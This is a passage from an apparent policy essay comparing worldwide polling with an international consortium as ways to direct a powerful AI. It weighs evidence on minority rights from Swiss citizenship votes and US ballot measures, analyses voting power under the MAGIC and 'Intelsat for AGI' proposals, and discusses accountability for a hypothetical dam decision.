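Interviews with the municipalities' chief administrators provide more direct evidence. Of the 37 who offered an explanation for the rise, 25 said the council's duty to justify refusals played a major role. One said that councillors "cannot afford to decide based on emotions like the voters".

In the cantons of Bern and Zurich, councils that had lost many appeals in one year naturalised about 40 per cent more people the next. Unsuccessful appeals had no such effect, so the councils weren't just trying to avoid paperwork. Where citizens still voted, successful appeals made no detectable difference, but the 79 yearly observations from 35 towns are too few to rule out an effect as large as the one on councils.

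The duty to give reasons is the most likely explanation, though the evidence doesn't prove it. Electoral pressure is an unlikely alternative, since hardly any applicants could vote in council elections.

Discussion alone seems to have helped little. The switch to councils raised naturalisation rates by about 80 per cent in towns that had used secret ballots and about 72 per cent in towns that had voted at assemblies. If discussion had made citizens much fairer, the assembly towns would have had less room to improve. This is a warning for the consortium design, whose supporters often point out that delegates deliberate. The Swiss councils deliberated too, but they also had to defend their decisions in court.

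### What voters did and what they told pollsters

An earlier study, *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013), examined the results of 2,429 secret ballots on individual applicants, held in 44 municipalities between 1970 and 2003. Before each vote, citizens received a leaflet describing the applicant. The researchers used the same leaflets, so they knew nearly everything a typical voter knew about each applicant.

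On average, 37 per cent of voters voted no, and about a quarter of applicants were rejected. Country of origin mattered more than anything else in the leaflet. The table shows how various characteristics changed the share of no votes when the others stayed the same.

| Characteristic | Change in "no" votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| From the former Yugoslavia, compared with northern or western Europe | +14.6 |
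| From Turkey, compared with northern or western Europe | +13.3 |
| "Indistinguishable" from a Swiss citizen, according to officials | −3.1 |
| Highly skilled job, compared with a low-skilled one | −2.6 |
| Born in Switzerland | −2.1 |
| Ten more years in the country | −1.7 |

Speaking the local dialect perfectly made no significant difference. Applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia were about 30 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from northern or western Europe.

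Some of these voters may have used origin to guess how well someone had integrated. A good job or education helped Turkish and Yugoslav applicants more than it helped Germans, which is consistent with this. Hainmueller and Hangartner attribute roughly 40 per cent of the gap to such guesswork and 60 per cent to dislike of the groups. The gap was 20 to 30 points in the towns most hostile to immigration and 3 to 10 points in the least hostile. The motive made little difference to the applicant, and Swiss law forbids both kinds of discrimination.

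Swiss voters seemed much less prejudiced in polls. In 2008, 88 per cent agreed that naturalisation decisions should be free of discrimination by origin. In a 2002 survey, 74 per cent favoured admitting immigrants from poorer European countries, compared with 69 per cent for richer ones. People may have given interviewers respectable answers but acted on their prejudices in a secret ballot.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks. The surveys covered the whole country, not just these 44 towns, and a majority vote can discriminate even if most voters don't. A gap of 15 points requires only about 15 voters in 100 to change their vote because of an applicant's origin. So 88 per cent could have meant what they said, and the rest could still have tipped many of the closer votes.

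### Ballot measures in the United States

American research covers far more kinds of decision, but a fair comparison is hard to find. In a 1997 study of ballot measures on civil rights, the political scientist Barbara Gamble found that voters had approved more than three quarters of those that restricted minority rights, compared with about a third of all initiatives and popular referendums.

Critics objected to her choice of cases. Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler replied in 1998 that the results depended heavily on small local electorates, and that larger ones were less likely to restrict rights. This fits Madison's hope that no single interest would dominate a large republic. Bruno Frey and Lorenz Goette found that minorities had done considerably better in Swiss referendums. A count of ballot measures also leaves out the laws that legislatures passed without a popular vote. If voters approve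 eight of ten hostile proposals, the minority has lost eight times, but a legislature might have approved all ten.

In 2002 Zoltan Hajnal, Elisabeth Gerber and Hugh Louch studied Californian ballot measures of every kind. Black, Latino and Asian American voters were on the winning side nearly as often as white voters, but Latino voters did much worse on the few measures that targeted minorities. A voter who wins sixty votes on roads and bonds still has a serious grievance if she loses the one on whether her children may go to school.

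In *Majority Rule*, Lewis (2008) compared states that let citizens make laws by ballot with states that don't. He included laws passed by legislatures, because the threat of a ballot measure can change what legislators do. He looked at both policies that help minorities, such as hate-crime laws, and policies that restrict them, such as bans on same-sex marriage. Lewis concluded that direct democracy tends to increase the risk to minority rights, but that the effect may depend on how the public feels about the group. When the majority wants a policy aimed at a minority, direct democracy makes that policy more likely.

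His comparison is better than a simple count, but states with and without ballot initiatives differ in many other ways. For example, initiatives are much less common in the South, where race relations have a different history. Researchers must also decide what counts as a loss for minorities. Lewis reports that 11 of the 12 measures on minority rights in 2006 went against minorities. One of the 11 was a Michigan ban on affirmative action, but supporters of the ban would say that it treats everyone equally.

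The economist John Matsusaka has long doubted that direct democracy is the problem. In a 2005 article that Hainmueller and Hangartner quote, he pointed out that legislatures passed almost all the Jim Crow laws that segregated the South, and that elected representatives interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Matsusaka (2025) wrote that most of the evidence doesn't support the fear that direct democracy will undermine minority rights. But he called that evidence limited and mixed, and listed the risk to minorities among the questions that need better answers.

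This is a reasonable summary of the American research, but the Swiss study of councils finds a clear difference for one kind of decision. Hainmueller and Hangartner themselves say it would be unwise to conclude that direct democracy generally harms minorities.

### Recent votes on both sides

In 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that the federal constitution doesn't protect a right to abortion. Many state legislatures then restricted abortion, and campaigners turned to ballot measures. *The Promise and Peril of Direct Democracy After Dobbs* (Murray and Shaw, 2026) notes that voters protected abortion rights in conservative states such as Kansas and Missouri as well as liberal ones such as Vermont and New York. *The Global State of Direct Democracy Report 2026* (Egger and Magni-Berton, 2026) counts ten states with citizen-initiated amendments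 in 2024.

These votes show that citizens can be more protective of a right than their legislators are. But abortion rights won where most voters supported them, so the results aren't evidence that citizens will protect an unpopular group. Murray and Shaw see little reason to expect direct democracy to do so reliably. They found that before the Supreme Court recognised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, dozens of state ballots included measures against it, and only three measures, in Maine, Maryland and Washington, secured it.

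Egger and Magni-Berton's examples from other countries fit the same pattern. In 2024 about 60 per cent of Uruguay's voters rejected a proposal to let police search homes at night with a judge's approval. In 2021 voters in Nauru, a small Pacific state, barred naturalised citizens and their descendants from standing for parliament. Night searches could have affected any voter in Uruguay, but most voters in Nauru lost no rights under the ban.

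### Why the findings differ

Part of the explanation is that voters have had different jobs. Matsusaka lists the separation of powers as a safeguard, because citizens who pass a law don't administer it. In the Swiss towns, voters did administer the law. Parliament had already set the requirements for citizenship, and voters decided whether an individual applicant, such as a Turkish mechanic, met them. Someone can sincerely support a fair rule and still apply it unfairly to a named applicant.

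A national vote in 2008 fits this explanation. Swiss voters had discriminated against individual applicants in local ballots on citizenship. But when the Swiss People's Party proposed letting municipalities bring back these secret ballots and removing the right to appeal, 64 per cent of voters nationwide rejected the proposal.

Hainmueller and Hangartner expected the opposite, that votes on whole groups would be harsher than votes on individuals. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to judge a member of a group more kindly than the group itself. Nauru's vote and the American marriage bans support this expectation. A general law seems to protect minorities only if it also applies to the majority.

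Ballot campaigns can make this worse by drawing attention to the group. Donovan (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Campaigns Against Minorities*, explains that a single issue seldom dominates an election for governor because voters also consider the candidates' parties, records and characters. In a ballot on a minority's rights, voters have little else to consider, and those who know nothing about the details can vote based on whether they like the group. Donovan also describes a pattern of backlash, in which campaigners use the ballot to repeal protections that minorities have won from courts or legislatures.

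Courts have also limited the damage, so it is hard to judge what popular votes would do on their own. Murray and Shaw describe many measures that ended up in court.

| Vote | What voters approved | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| California, 1964 | A right to refuse to sell or rent a home, overriding the state's fair-housing law | The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1967 |
| Akron, Ohio, 1964 | A requirement for a public vote on any law against racial discrimination in housing | The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1969 |
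| Colorado, 1992 | A ban on laws protecting gay people from discrimination | The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1996 |
| California, 1994 | No public schooling or non-emergency health care for undocumented immigrants | A federal court found nearly all of it unconstitutional |
| Michigan, 2006 | A ban on affirmative action in public employment, education and contracting | The US Supreme Court upheld it in 2014 |

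The Akron rule allowed fair-housing laws but required voters to approve them, so people seeking protection from discrimination had to win over the majority they wanted protection from. A rule about which decisions go to a poll can therefore hurt a minority before anyone votes.

Finally, the answer depends on who would decide instead. Direct voting compares well with a legislature that is more hostile to a right than the public is, as with abortion in several American states, but poorly with a Swiss council that must defend its decisions before a judge. Neither case shows how voters would compare with a consortium of governments, some of which might persecute minorities at home.

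### From Swiss towns to a worldwide poll

If the AI polled people on which named patients should receive a scarce medicine, it would repeat the Swiss procedure. A patient who lost would know how many people voted against her but not why, so she would have no reasons to challenge on appeal. It would be safer to poll people on a general rule, such as treating the sickest first, and have the AI apply it to patients whose names and origins voters never see. But voters could still choose a rule that excludes foreigners.

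The AI could easily ask each voter for a reason, but a prejudiced voter could write "poorly integrated". Even honest reasons might not add up to a collective one, because a million people can reject the same patient for a hundred different reasons. A council has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, but its members can agree on a written statement, which a court can compare with the applicant's file.

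Another danger arises when the AI uses past votes to decide cases that nobody has voted on. An AI that learned from the 2,429 Swiss ballots would find that country of origin was the best predictor of what voters wanted. If it followed that pattern, it would discriminate against Turkish applicants in towns that had never voted on one. It could instead follow the 88 per cent who told pollsters they opposed discrimination, but then it would be using people's poll answers to overrule their votes. Someone would have to tell it beforehand whether to follow the votes or the poll.

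The Swiss results may not hold for a much larger electorate. The 44 towns had between 563 and 22,441 voters each, and applicants from the former Yugoslavia did about as badly in towns with more than 5,000 voters as in smaller ones. In a poll of all humanity, however, no nationality would have a majority, so a group that always loses at home might find allies abroad. It might also face many more people who know nothing about it. Nobody has held such a vote, so there is no direct evidence either way.

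Unlike the Swiss applicants, minorities would also have a vote under the polling design. That would help a group large enough to swing close decisions, but it would do almost nothing for the 40,000 people in the valley.

More frequent polls could help people correct mistakes. California's voters restricted teaching in languages other than English in 1998 and lifted the restrictions only in 2016, after many of the affected children had left school. An AI could repeat the question every year, but a minority would then have to defend the same right each time, and the campaigns could harm the minority even when it won. Donovan argues that the campaigns against same-sex marriage in 2004 could make the public less sympathetic to gay men and lesbians as a group.

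The biggest difference from American ballot measures is that the polling design, in its simple form, has no court or other body that can strike down a result. The AI might also carry out the result within hours. Opponents of American ballot measures have often had time to challenge them, and several of the harshest measures never took full effect. Counts of past ballot measures could therefore understate the danger of a poll that nobody can appeal.

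A consortium wouldn't automatically treat minorities better. If Hainmueller and Hangartner are right, the Swiss councils treated citizenship applicants more fairly because they had to give reasons that a court could reject. Delegates who met in private and didn't have to explain their decisions could harm a minority as easily as a majority of voters could.

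## How would a human-run consortium decide, and whom would it leave out?

The Swiss councils had to defend their decisions in court, but there may be no court with authority over an international consortium. Its members would then depend mainly on its voting rules for protection, and people in other countries would have no vote. Researchers have published two fairly concrete plans for such a body, but only one specifies voting rules.

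### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a highly secure institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do.) Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ calculations per training run, which today's leading models far exceed. Members would also order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger jobs, check that other members were doing the same, and stop exporting advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

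The institution would first build systems about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for new ideas. Members would share the benefits, which would probably be scientific discoveries at first and large profits later. Any country could join the ban, but few people would have access to the most sensitive research.

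Hausenloy and colleagues don't propose a voting rule. They suggest that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion the project, but don't say how many votes either would have or whether either could veto a decision. Members could disagree about how far to lower the computing limit as training methods improved, whether a system was safe enough to extend, and which discoveries to release. Sharing the benefits "equitably" could mean equal amounts per country, equal amounts per person, or amounts that depend on what each country paid. If the United States and China both had vetoes, either could block any change to the limit, while one vote per state would give Luxembourg as much say as China.

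### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after a body founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. The new body would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and its members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

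The consortium would have nine founding states. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence in an alliance called the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany help make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Taiwan is even more important to chip production, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Forethought presumes that the United States wouldn't accept China as a founder. Taiwan and China could join later as ordinary members.

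Votes depend on equity, meaning shares in the project, which Forethought would divide as follows:

| Who holds the shares | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Companies and individuals would receive profits but no votes. A country would need more than 1 per cent of the investment to have a representative on the board of governors.

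Most decisions would require more than half the votes. Major decisions would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include choosing the company that develops the AI, limiting the values it may follow, deciding when to deploy a model, and amending the treaty. The list doesn't cover what a deployed model does each day, so an instruction to dam a river and flood a valley might count as an ordinary decision.

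### Votes and voting power

A member's voting power can differ greatly from its share of the votes. Suppose three states have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51. Each of the two smaller states can change the result only if the 50-vote state votes yes and the other smaller state votes no. The two therefore have equal power, although one has 49 times as many votes as the other.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. To calculate it for a member, you count the combinations of yes and no votes by the others in which that member's vote would change the result. In the example, each state faces four possible combinations of votes from the other two. The largest state decides the result in three of its four, and each of the others does so in one.

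A member can even have a vote that never affects the result. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had 1 of the 17 votes in the council of the European Economic Community, and a proposal from the Community's executive needed 12 to pass. Luxembourg could have changed the result only if the other five countries had cast exactly 11 yes votes, which was impossible because each of them had two or four votes.

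The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes in Intelsat for AGI, so it would win ordinary decisions even if every other member voted against it. A country that bought all 23 per cent of the shares on sale would have no more power over these decisions than a country that bought none.

The United States could block any major decision, because the other members would have at most 48 per cent of the votes. Any four of the nine founders could also block one, because only five would be left to support it. The four founders outside the Five Eyes could therefore stop the other five from acting alone. The four smallest founders, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, could also block a major decision, although they have only about 90 million people combined.

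The non-founding countries could block a major decision only with help from at least one founder. Even if they bought every share on sale and could vote with all the reserved shares, they would have 33 per cent of the votes. The founders would have 67 per cent, just over the two thirds they need.

The next table shows how often each founder's vote would change the result if the nine founders were the only voters. For each founder, the other eight can vote in 256 ways. The calculation sets the threshold at two thirds of the votes members hold, so unsold shares don't affect it.

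| | United States | Each other founder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | 256 of 256 (100%) | 0 of 256 (0%) |
| Major decisions, with the test of six founders | 93 of 256 (36%) | 35 of 256 (14%) |
| Major decisions, without that test | 256 of 256 (100%) | 0 of 256 (0%) |

The United States holds 52 of the founders' 67 shares, or 78 per cent, so it would make major decisions alone if not for the test of six founders. The test reduces its power on those decisions to less than three times that of another founder, although it holds about 28 times as many shares as the average other founder.

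Forethought's summary of the plan includes this test, but its draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. Selling shares to companies wouldn't fix the problem, since those shares carry no votes. If companies bought all 23 per cent, and countries could vote with the reserved 10 per cent, the United States would still have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to rewrite the limits on the AI's values on its own.

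If major decisions instead required two thirds of all shares, including unsold ones, the founders would need almost all of their 67 per cent to pass one. Until other countries bought shares, any founder with more than about a third of 1 per cent could block a decision. A charter would have to specify whether unsold shares count towards the total.

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic because close allies often vote together and the United States could put pressure on the other members. But the index is useful for finding members whose votes could never change the outcome.

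The nine founding countries have about 765 million people, or 9 per cent of the world's population. The United States, with about 4 per cent of the world's population, would have more than half the votes.

### How existing organisations vote

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) is an informal review that relied heavily on conversations with language models, so its details need checking. It describes a trade-off between the safety of unanimity and the speed of majority voting, like the one Buchanan and Tullock weighed, except that states can also refuse to join. States that expect to be outvoted may stay out of a body that decides by majority. Giving powerful states more votes makes them more likely to join but leaves weaker members more exposed.

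The history of five voting systems shows how this has worked in practice.

| Organisation | Rule for important decisions | Who can block | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, from 1964 | The United States plus 12.5% of the votes | The United States, or the European members together | A new treaty that reduced American power |
| Intelsat, from 1973 | At least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors | The United States with three other governors | Competing networks, then privatisation in 2001 |
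| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 85% of the votes | The United States, or any group with more than 15% | Slow reform and rival lenders |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Any of the five permanent members, or any seven members | Deadlock during much of the Cold War |
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | One vote per state, usually a majority | No single state on ordinary matters | Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983 |

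Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that under Intelsat's first rules, the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 per cent between them, so a decision that needed 12.5 per cent beyond the American share also needed some European support. If members couldn't agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, and the United States could go ahead without the Europeans. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

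The Europeans accepted these terms because they couldn't yet build a rival system, and because the United States promised to renegotiate. The 1971 treaty, published by the United Nations, took effect in 1973. It stopped any governor from casting more than 40 per cent of the votes and divided the excess equally among the others. A proposal could pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of 20, any 17 could therefore outvote the United States, the largest member. Every proposal needed at least four supporters, so two or three large members couldn't decide everything.

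The Soviet Union launched a competing system in 1971, but it stayed small. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. Forethought attributes Intelsat's privatisation to this competition and the end of the Cold War, so the privatisation isn't evidence that the voting rules failed.

The IMF lends to countries in financial crises. The United States had about a third of its votes in 1945 and now has 16.5 per cent, which is still enough to block anything that needs 85 per cent. Members agreed in 2010 to give China and other developing countries more votes, but the reform took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it. China's share rose from 3.7 to about 6.1 per cent, still far below its share of the world economy. Meanwhile, China and other emerging economies set up two development banks of their own. China has 26.1 per cent of the votes in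 one, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, so it can veto major decisions there, as the United States can at the IMF.

China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States each have a veto in the UN Security Council. Ignoring abstentions, each has about ten times the voting power of any of the ten temporary members, as measured by the Banzhaf index. American and Soviet vetoes prevented most peacekeeping missions during the Cold War, and the number of missions grew quickly afterwards. A consortium with similar vetoes could leave an AI without instructions during a dispute between great powers. That might be safer than letting either side use the AI, but not if it needed permission to stop an epidemic.

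A state can have more influence than its formal vote suggests, as happened at CERN. In June 1994, 17 of its 19 members supported building the Large Hadron Collider, but Germany and Britain held up approval for six months, until the host countries, France and Switzerland, agreed to pay more. The other members needed Germany's and Britain's money as well as their votes. Even if a charter gave the United States only one vote in Intelsat for AGI, it would have a similar advantage, since it would pay half the costs and host half the computers.

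Refusing to give a powerful state extra votes also creates a problem, because that state may stay out. According to Forethought's review, members of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters, rejected weighted voting, and the United States never joined. A consortium could represent the world's population fairly and still have no control over the country most likely to build the AI.

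### What votes cost poor countries

Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, compiled records of more than 60 international organisations from 1920 to 2024, partly by digitising old financial reports. They compared what each country paid, how many votes it had and which countries received money. They also ranked countries by income per person and divided them into five groups, each with a fifth of the world's population.

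Countries in the poorest group would have to spend about 26 times as large a share of their GDP (annual economic output) as countries in the richest group to buy 1 per cent of the votes in the IMF, and about 21 times as large a share in the World Bank. The richest group has nearly 70 per cent of the IMF's votes, and the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, has about 41 per cent. A citizen of a rich country has roughly 14 times as much voting power as a citizen of a poorer one.

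Any organisation that sold votes at a fixed price would produce a gap like this 26-fold difference, since a billion dollars is a much larger part of a small economy. Poor countries buy far fewer votes, so they don't pay 26 times as much in total. But Druschke and Nievas found that the poorest countries' total payments into the IMF are still larger, relative to GDP, than those of the richest.

Intelsat for AGI would sell votes too. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members raised that much by selling shares, a 1 per cent share would cost $10 billion. That is about 0.03 per cent of annual GDP for the United States, but 10 per cent for a country with a $100 billion economy. The smaller country would still need slightly more than 1 per cent for a board seat.

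The reserved shares would help only a little. Half would be divided equally among countries and half by population, so a country of 50 million people would receive about 0.06 per cent. It might get useful income, but almost no influence.

Druschke and Nievas also examined who receives loans. Between 2010 and 2023, 67 per cent of IMF lending went to the quarter of developing countries that had signed the most cooperation agreements with G7 members over the previous five years. These countries had only 6 per cent of the developing world's population. In the United Nations, where most bodies give each state one vote, countries with close ties to the Security Council's permanent members had 26 per cent of the population and received 20 per cent of the money.

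Rich countries may sign agreements with countries that would have received loans anyway. The IMF also lends mostly during crises, so a few large borrowers can dominate its figures. To reduce these problems, Druschke and Nievas studied what happened when governments lost elections. After a government with close G7 ties lost power, lending by the World Bank's main lending arm fell by about a third compared with lending after other governments lost. They found no significant effect for the IMF or the United Nations.

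Druschke and Nievas warn that their results show a systematic pattern but don't strictly prove cause and effect. The contrast with the United Nations is also less clear in one of their checks, which compared countries with their own past and found that UN money rose with the number of agreements too. The evidence is stronger for the World Bank's main lending arm than for organisations that tie votes to money in general. Still, the evidence gives a non-member good reason to worry if a few rich states were to decide which countries the AI should help.

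Tying votes to payments also makes reform harder. If a rich country agreed to pay a larger share, it would gain votes, so poorer members would have to give up influence to pay less. The United Nations General Assembly avoids this problem because every country has one vote whatever it pays. In 1998, UN members cut the minimum contribution from 0.01 to 0.001 per cent of the budget, which helped the smallest and poorest countries without reducing their votes.

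### Protecting governments and protecting people

A veto protects the government that holds it. If each of the five river states had a veto, the valley's government could block the dam, even though the valley's inhabitants could never win a majority poll.

But the inhabitants would still depend on that government to use its veto for them. A government that was persecuting a minority of its own people could even use its veto to stop the consortium from telling the AI to send them food or medicine. In a worldwide poll, that minority could at least look for support among voters abroad.

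Intelsat for AGI would protect a founder on major decisions only if that founder had enough allies. New Zealand would need three other founders to block a proposal, so without them it could lose every major vote. A Māori community that disagreed with New Zealand's government would be in an even weaker position because it would have no delegate of its own. The consortium would record New Zealand's vote but not the community's objection.

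The 91 per cent of humanity outside the founding states would do even worse, though they would have about the same share of the votes in a poll of everyone. India could buy shares in this consortium, but it could never change an ordinary decision, and its 1.4 billion people would have no say in the founders' separate vote. If votes were based on population instead, Druschke and Nievas calculate that China and India would have more than a third of them, enough to block any proposal that needed two thirds. The other founders might refuse to join such a body, and it would still give minorities within China or India no separate vote.

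Most European Union laws need the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. This stops small states from outvoting most of the people, and a few large states from outvoting most of the governments. An AI consortium could use a similar rule, but each government would still vote on behalf of everyone in its country, including people it had never listened to.

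### Is a fairer consortium feasible?

Forethought admits that its founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but argues that the likely alternative is an AGI controlled by the United States alone, whether the government or a private company develops it. The United States might stay out if it had only an equal share of the votes, but 52 per cent might persuade it to join and accept some limits.

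Forethought also argues that other countries can get most of the benefits of an international project by influencing only a few decisions. Leaving daily management to the United States would make the project easier to set up and less bureaucratic. This is reasonable if the major decisions constrain the ordinary ones. For example, a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any one country could limit thousands of later instructions. But if the rule were vague, the United States would decide what it meant in practice, unless the charter made its interpretation a major decision too.

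The other founders have some bargaining power. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and several countries could offer money, researchers or a secure supply of parts. Forethought thinks such threats might not need to be very credible, since the plan asks the United States to give up so little. But such a small concession also makes the plan less attractive to everyone else.

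Countries that didn't join could still benefit if they stayed in good standing. They would have to avoid training very large models without permission and refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. In return, they would receive:

- cheap but restricted access to the project's AI
- the right to trade in AI products
- some of the profits
- a fair share of resources that become valuable because of AI
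- promises that members won't use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or persecute people on their own soil

The last promise could matter greatly to minorities inside member states. But enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the United States could block action against itself, and any four founders could protect an ally. Members would also decide whether an outside country was in good standing. If they decided it wasn't, the country would lose all these benefits and be unable to trade in AI, without having had a vote. MAGIC also uses shared benefits to attract countries, but reserves them for states that sign the treaty.

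Forethought also answers that the arrangement would be temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that the first AGI project might grow into a world government, which is a strong reason not to make its first charter permanent. The note still prefers a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares to a body of all countries, and rejects both one vote per person and one vote per country.

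Intelsat's members renegotiated, and the United States accepted a smaller share of the votes. But everyone had expected America's technical lead to shrink, so its allies could wait for better terms. With AGI, the lead might grow instead. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. By the time an AGI consortium renegotiated, the other members could have much less to bargain with than when they signed.

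## Who answers for a bad decision?

A consortium will sometimes make a terrible decision, whatever its voting rule, and so will the public. Suppose the five river countries approve the dam, and the AI starts filling the reservoir on 1 October. The replacement houses aren't finished, so the valley's 40,000 people spend the winter in tents, and 300 of them die.

In the polling design, 70 per cent of voters answered yes to the ballot question "Should the AI finish the dam this year?" In the consortium design, the delegates approved the October date by three votes to two, after their staff told them the houses would be ready. Under both designs, the survivors want to know who is responsible.

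### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister, and a forum, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor must disclose and justify what it did. The forum can then ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from criminal penalties to bad publicity. Bovens thinks consequences must be possible, though the forum needn't impose any.

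Transparency alone doesn't meet this definition, because the AI could publish every order it gave for concrete without anyone having to answer for the tents. Consultation doesn't meet it either, because it happens before a decision and accountability comes afterwards. Asking 100 million people about the dam gives them influence over it but doesn't require anyone to explain the deaths.

| Who had a part in it | Can anyone question them? | Can anyone remove them? |
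|---|---|---|
| **Polling design** | | |
| Voters who said yes | No, their ballots are secret | No |
| Whoever worded the ballot | Only if the rules require it | Only if the rules allow it |
| The AI | Yes, but it can show that it obeyed | Yes, but a faithful replacement would have obeyed too |
| **Consortium design** | | |
| Delegates who voted yes | Yes, if their votes are public | Yes, their governments can |
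| Staff who gave the advice | Yes, the delegates can | Yes, the consortium can |
| Member governments | Yes, where parliament and the press are free | Yes, where elections are free |
| The AI | Yes, as in the polling design | Yes, as in the polling design |

### When the voters decided

Under the polling design, the AI can publish the question, the count and everything it did afterwards, but not the voters' reasons, because nobody had to give any. Some may have assumed that the houses would be ready, and others may never have thought about the valley. Secret ballots help protect voters from threats and bribes, but they also leave the survivors with nobody to question. In Switzerland, councils that had to justify their refusals treated unpopular applicants for citizenship better than voters who didn't have to give reasons.

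The AI has a complete defence because people told it to finish the dam this year. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe a "direct democracy" model in which those who wield power are instruments of the people their actions affect. If the people give instructions in advance, accountability mechanisms are needed only when those in power disobey. The AI obeyed, so under this model no such mechanism is needed, even though 300 people died.

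That leaves whoever put the words "this year" on the ballot. Those two words probably did more harm than any one vote, so it seems fair to ask the author why they were there. But the author can reply that 70 million people were free to vote no. One remedy is to make the author a public official who must explain the wording to an assembly and can lose the job. This would help, but it would also give a few officials power over everyone, which polling was meant to avoid.

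Bovens describes representative democracy as a chain. Voters give power to representatives, who pass some of it to ministers, who pass some of it to civil servants. Each group answers to the one before it, so voters hold others to account but answer to no one. This matters more when voters give the orders than when they only choose officials.

Grant and Keohane point out another advantage of representation. People who didn't make the decisions can judge them "without being implicated in them themselves". A city tenant who voted for the dam has some reason not to look closely at what happened in the tents.

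### Can voters correct their own mistakes?

Supporters of polling can reply that voters don't need anyone to question them, because they live with what they choose. Suppose people vote to make electricity cheaper at night and more expensive during the day, and most of them turn out to hate it. They can reverse it at the next poll without an inquiry. Delegates might be slower to act if they were rich enough not to notice their bills. For decisions like this one, the reply seems largely right.

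It fails when the harm falls on other people. If everyone in the valley voted against the dam, all 70 million people who voted for it live somewhere else and now have cheaper electricity. Most have no personal reason to change their minds. People downstream in a sixth country may suffer without having a vote. Later voters can also be harmed, for example if today's electorate saves money by postponing repairs for 40 years.

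The reply also fails when the harm can't be undone. The AI could drain the reservoir, but it couldn't bring back people who had died. Even when the harm can be undone, voters have to know what caused it. If the AI acted on hundreds of polls a year, people might not be able to tell whether the dam, a new heating rule or a cold January had caused a rise in deaths.

A worldwide poll would make accountability harder. Grant and Keohane argued in 2005 that there was no global public able to judge how power was used, because few people followed world events closely or discussed them across borders. In surveys from 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15 per cent of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world. The internet may have changed this, but sending everyone the same ballot wouldn't by itself create such a public.

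A second poll would also not give the survivors a hearing. Bovens notes that public inquiries let victims voice their grievances and officials explain or excuse what they did, which can help bring a tragic period to an end.

### When delegates decided

The survivors have more people to question under the consortium design. A parliament can summon its country's delegate and ask whether he read the housing report. His government can dismiss him, and voters can vote out the government. A delegate who knows this has a reason to read the report before he votes.

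Besides dismissal, the consortium's officials could face trial in court, and its members could withhold money from it, as states have withheld dues from the United Nations. A polled majority has no budget to cut, and because it is anonymous, it has little reputation to lose.

But many people contributed to the October date, and outsiders may struggle to find out who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it:

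- Hold the organisation liable. The consortium pays compensation, and nobody has to work out which official was at fault.
- Hold the person at the top responsible. The chair resigns, even if she opposed the date.
- Hold every member responsible. All five delegates lose their seats, including the two who voted no.
- Judge each person's own contribution. An official who knew that the houses weren't ready faces worse consequences than one who trusted a bad report.

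Bovens considers judging each person individually by far the most morally defensible approach, but someone has to find out what each person knew. Compensation is simpler, and the polling design could provide it too, although the survivors would be among the taxpayers who paid for it.

Secrecy makes it nearly impossible for voters to judge each government individually. If the consortium announces only that the motion passed, all five governments can claim that their delegates voted against it. Three of them would be lying, but voters wouldn't know which. The consortium would have to keep some secrets, such as how to break into the AI, but it could still publish the delegates' votes and most of their reasons.

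The chain between the survivors and the staff is also long. A survivor complains to her member of parliament, who presses the government, which instructs its delegate, who raises the matter with the consortium, which questions its staff. If each step succeeded four times in five, only about a third of complaints would reach the staff.

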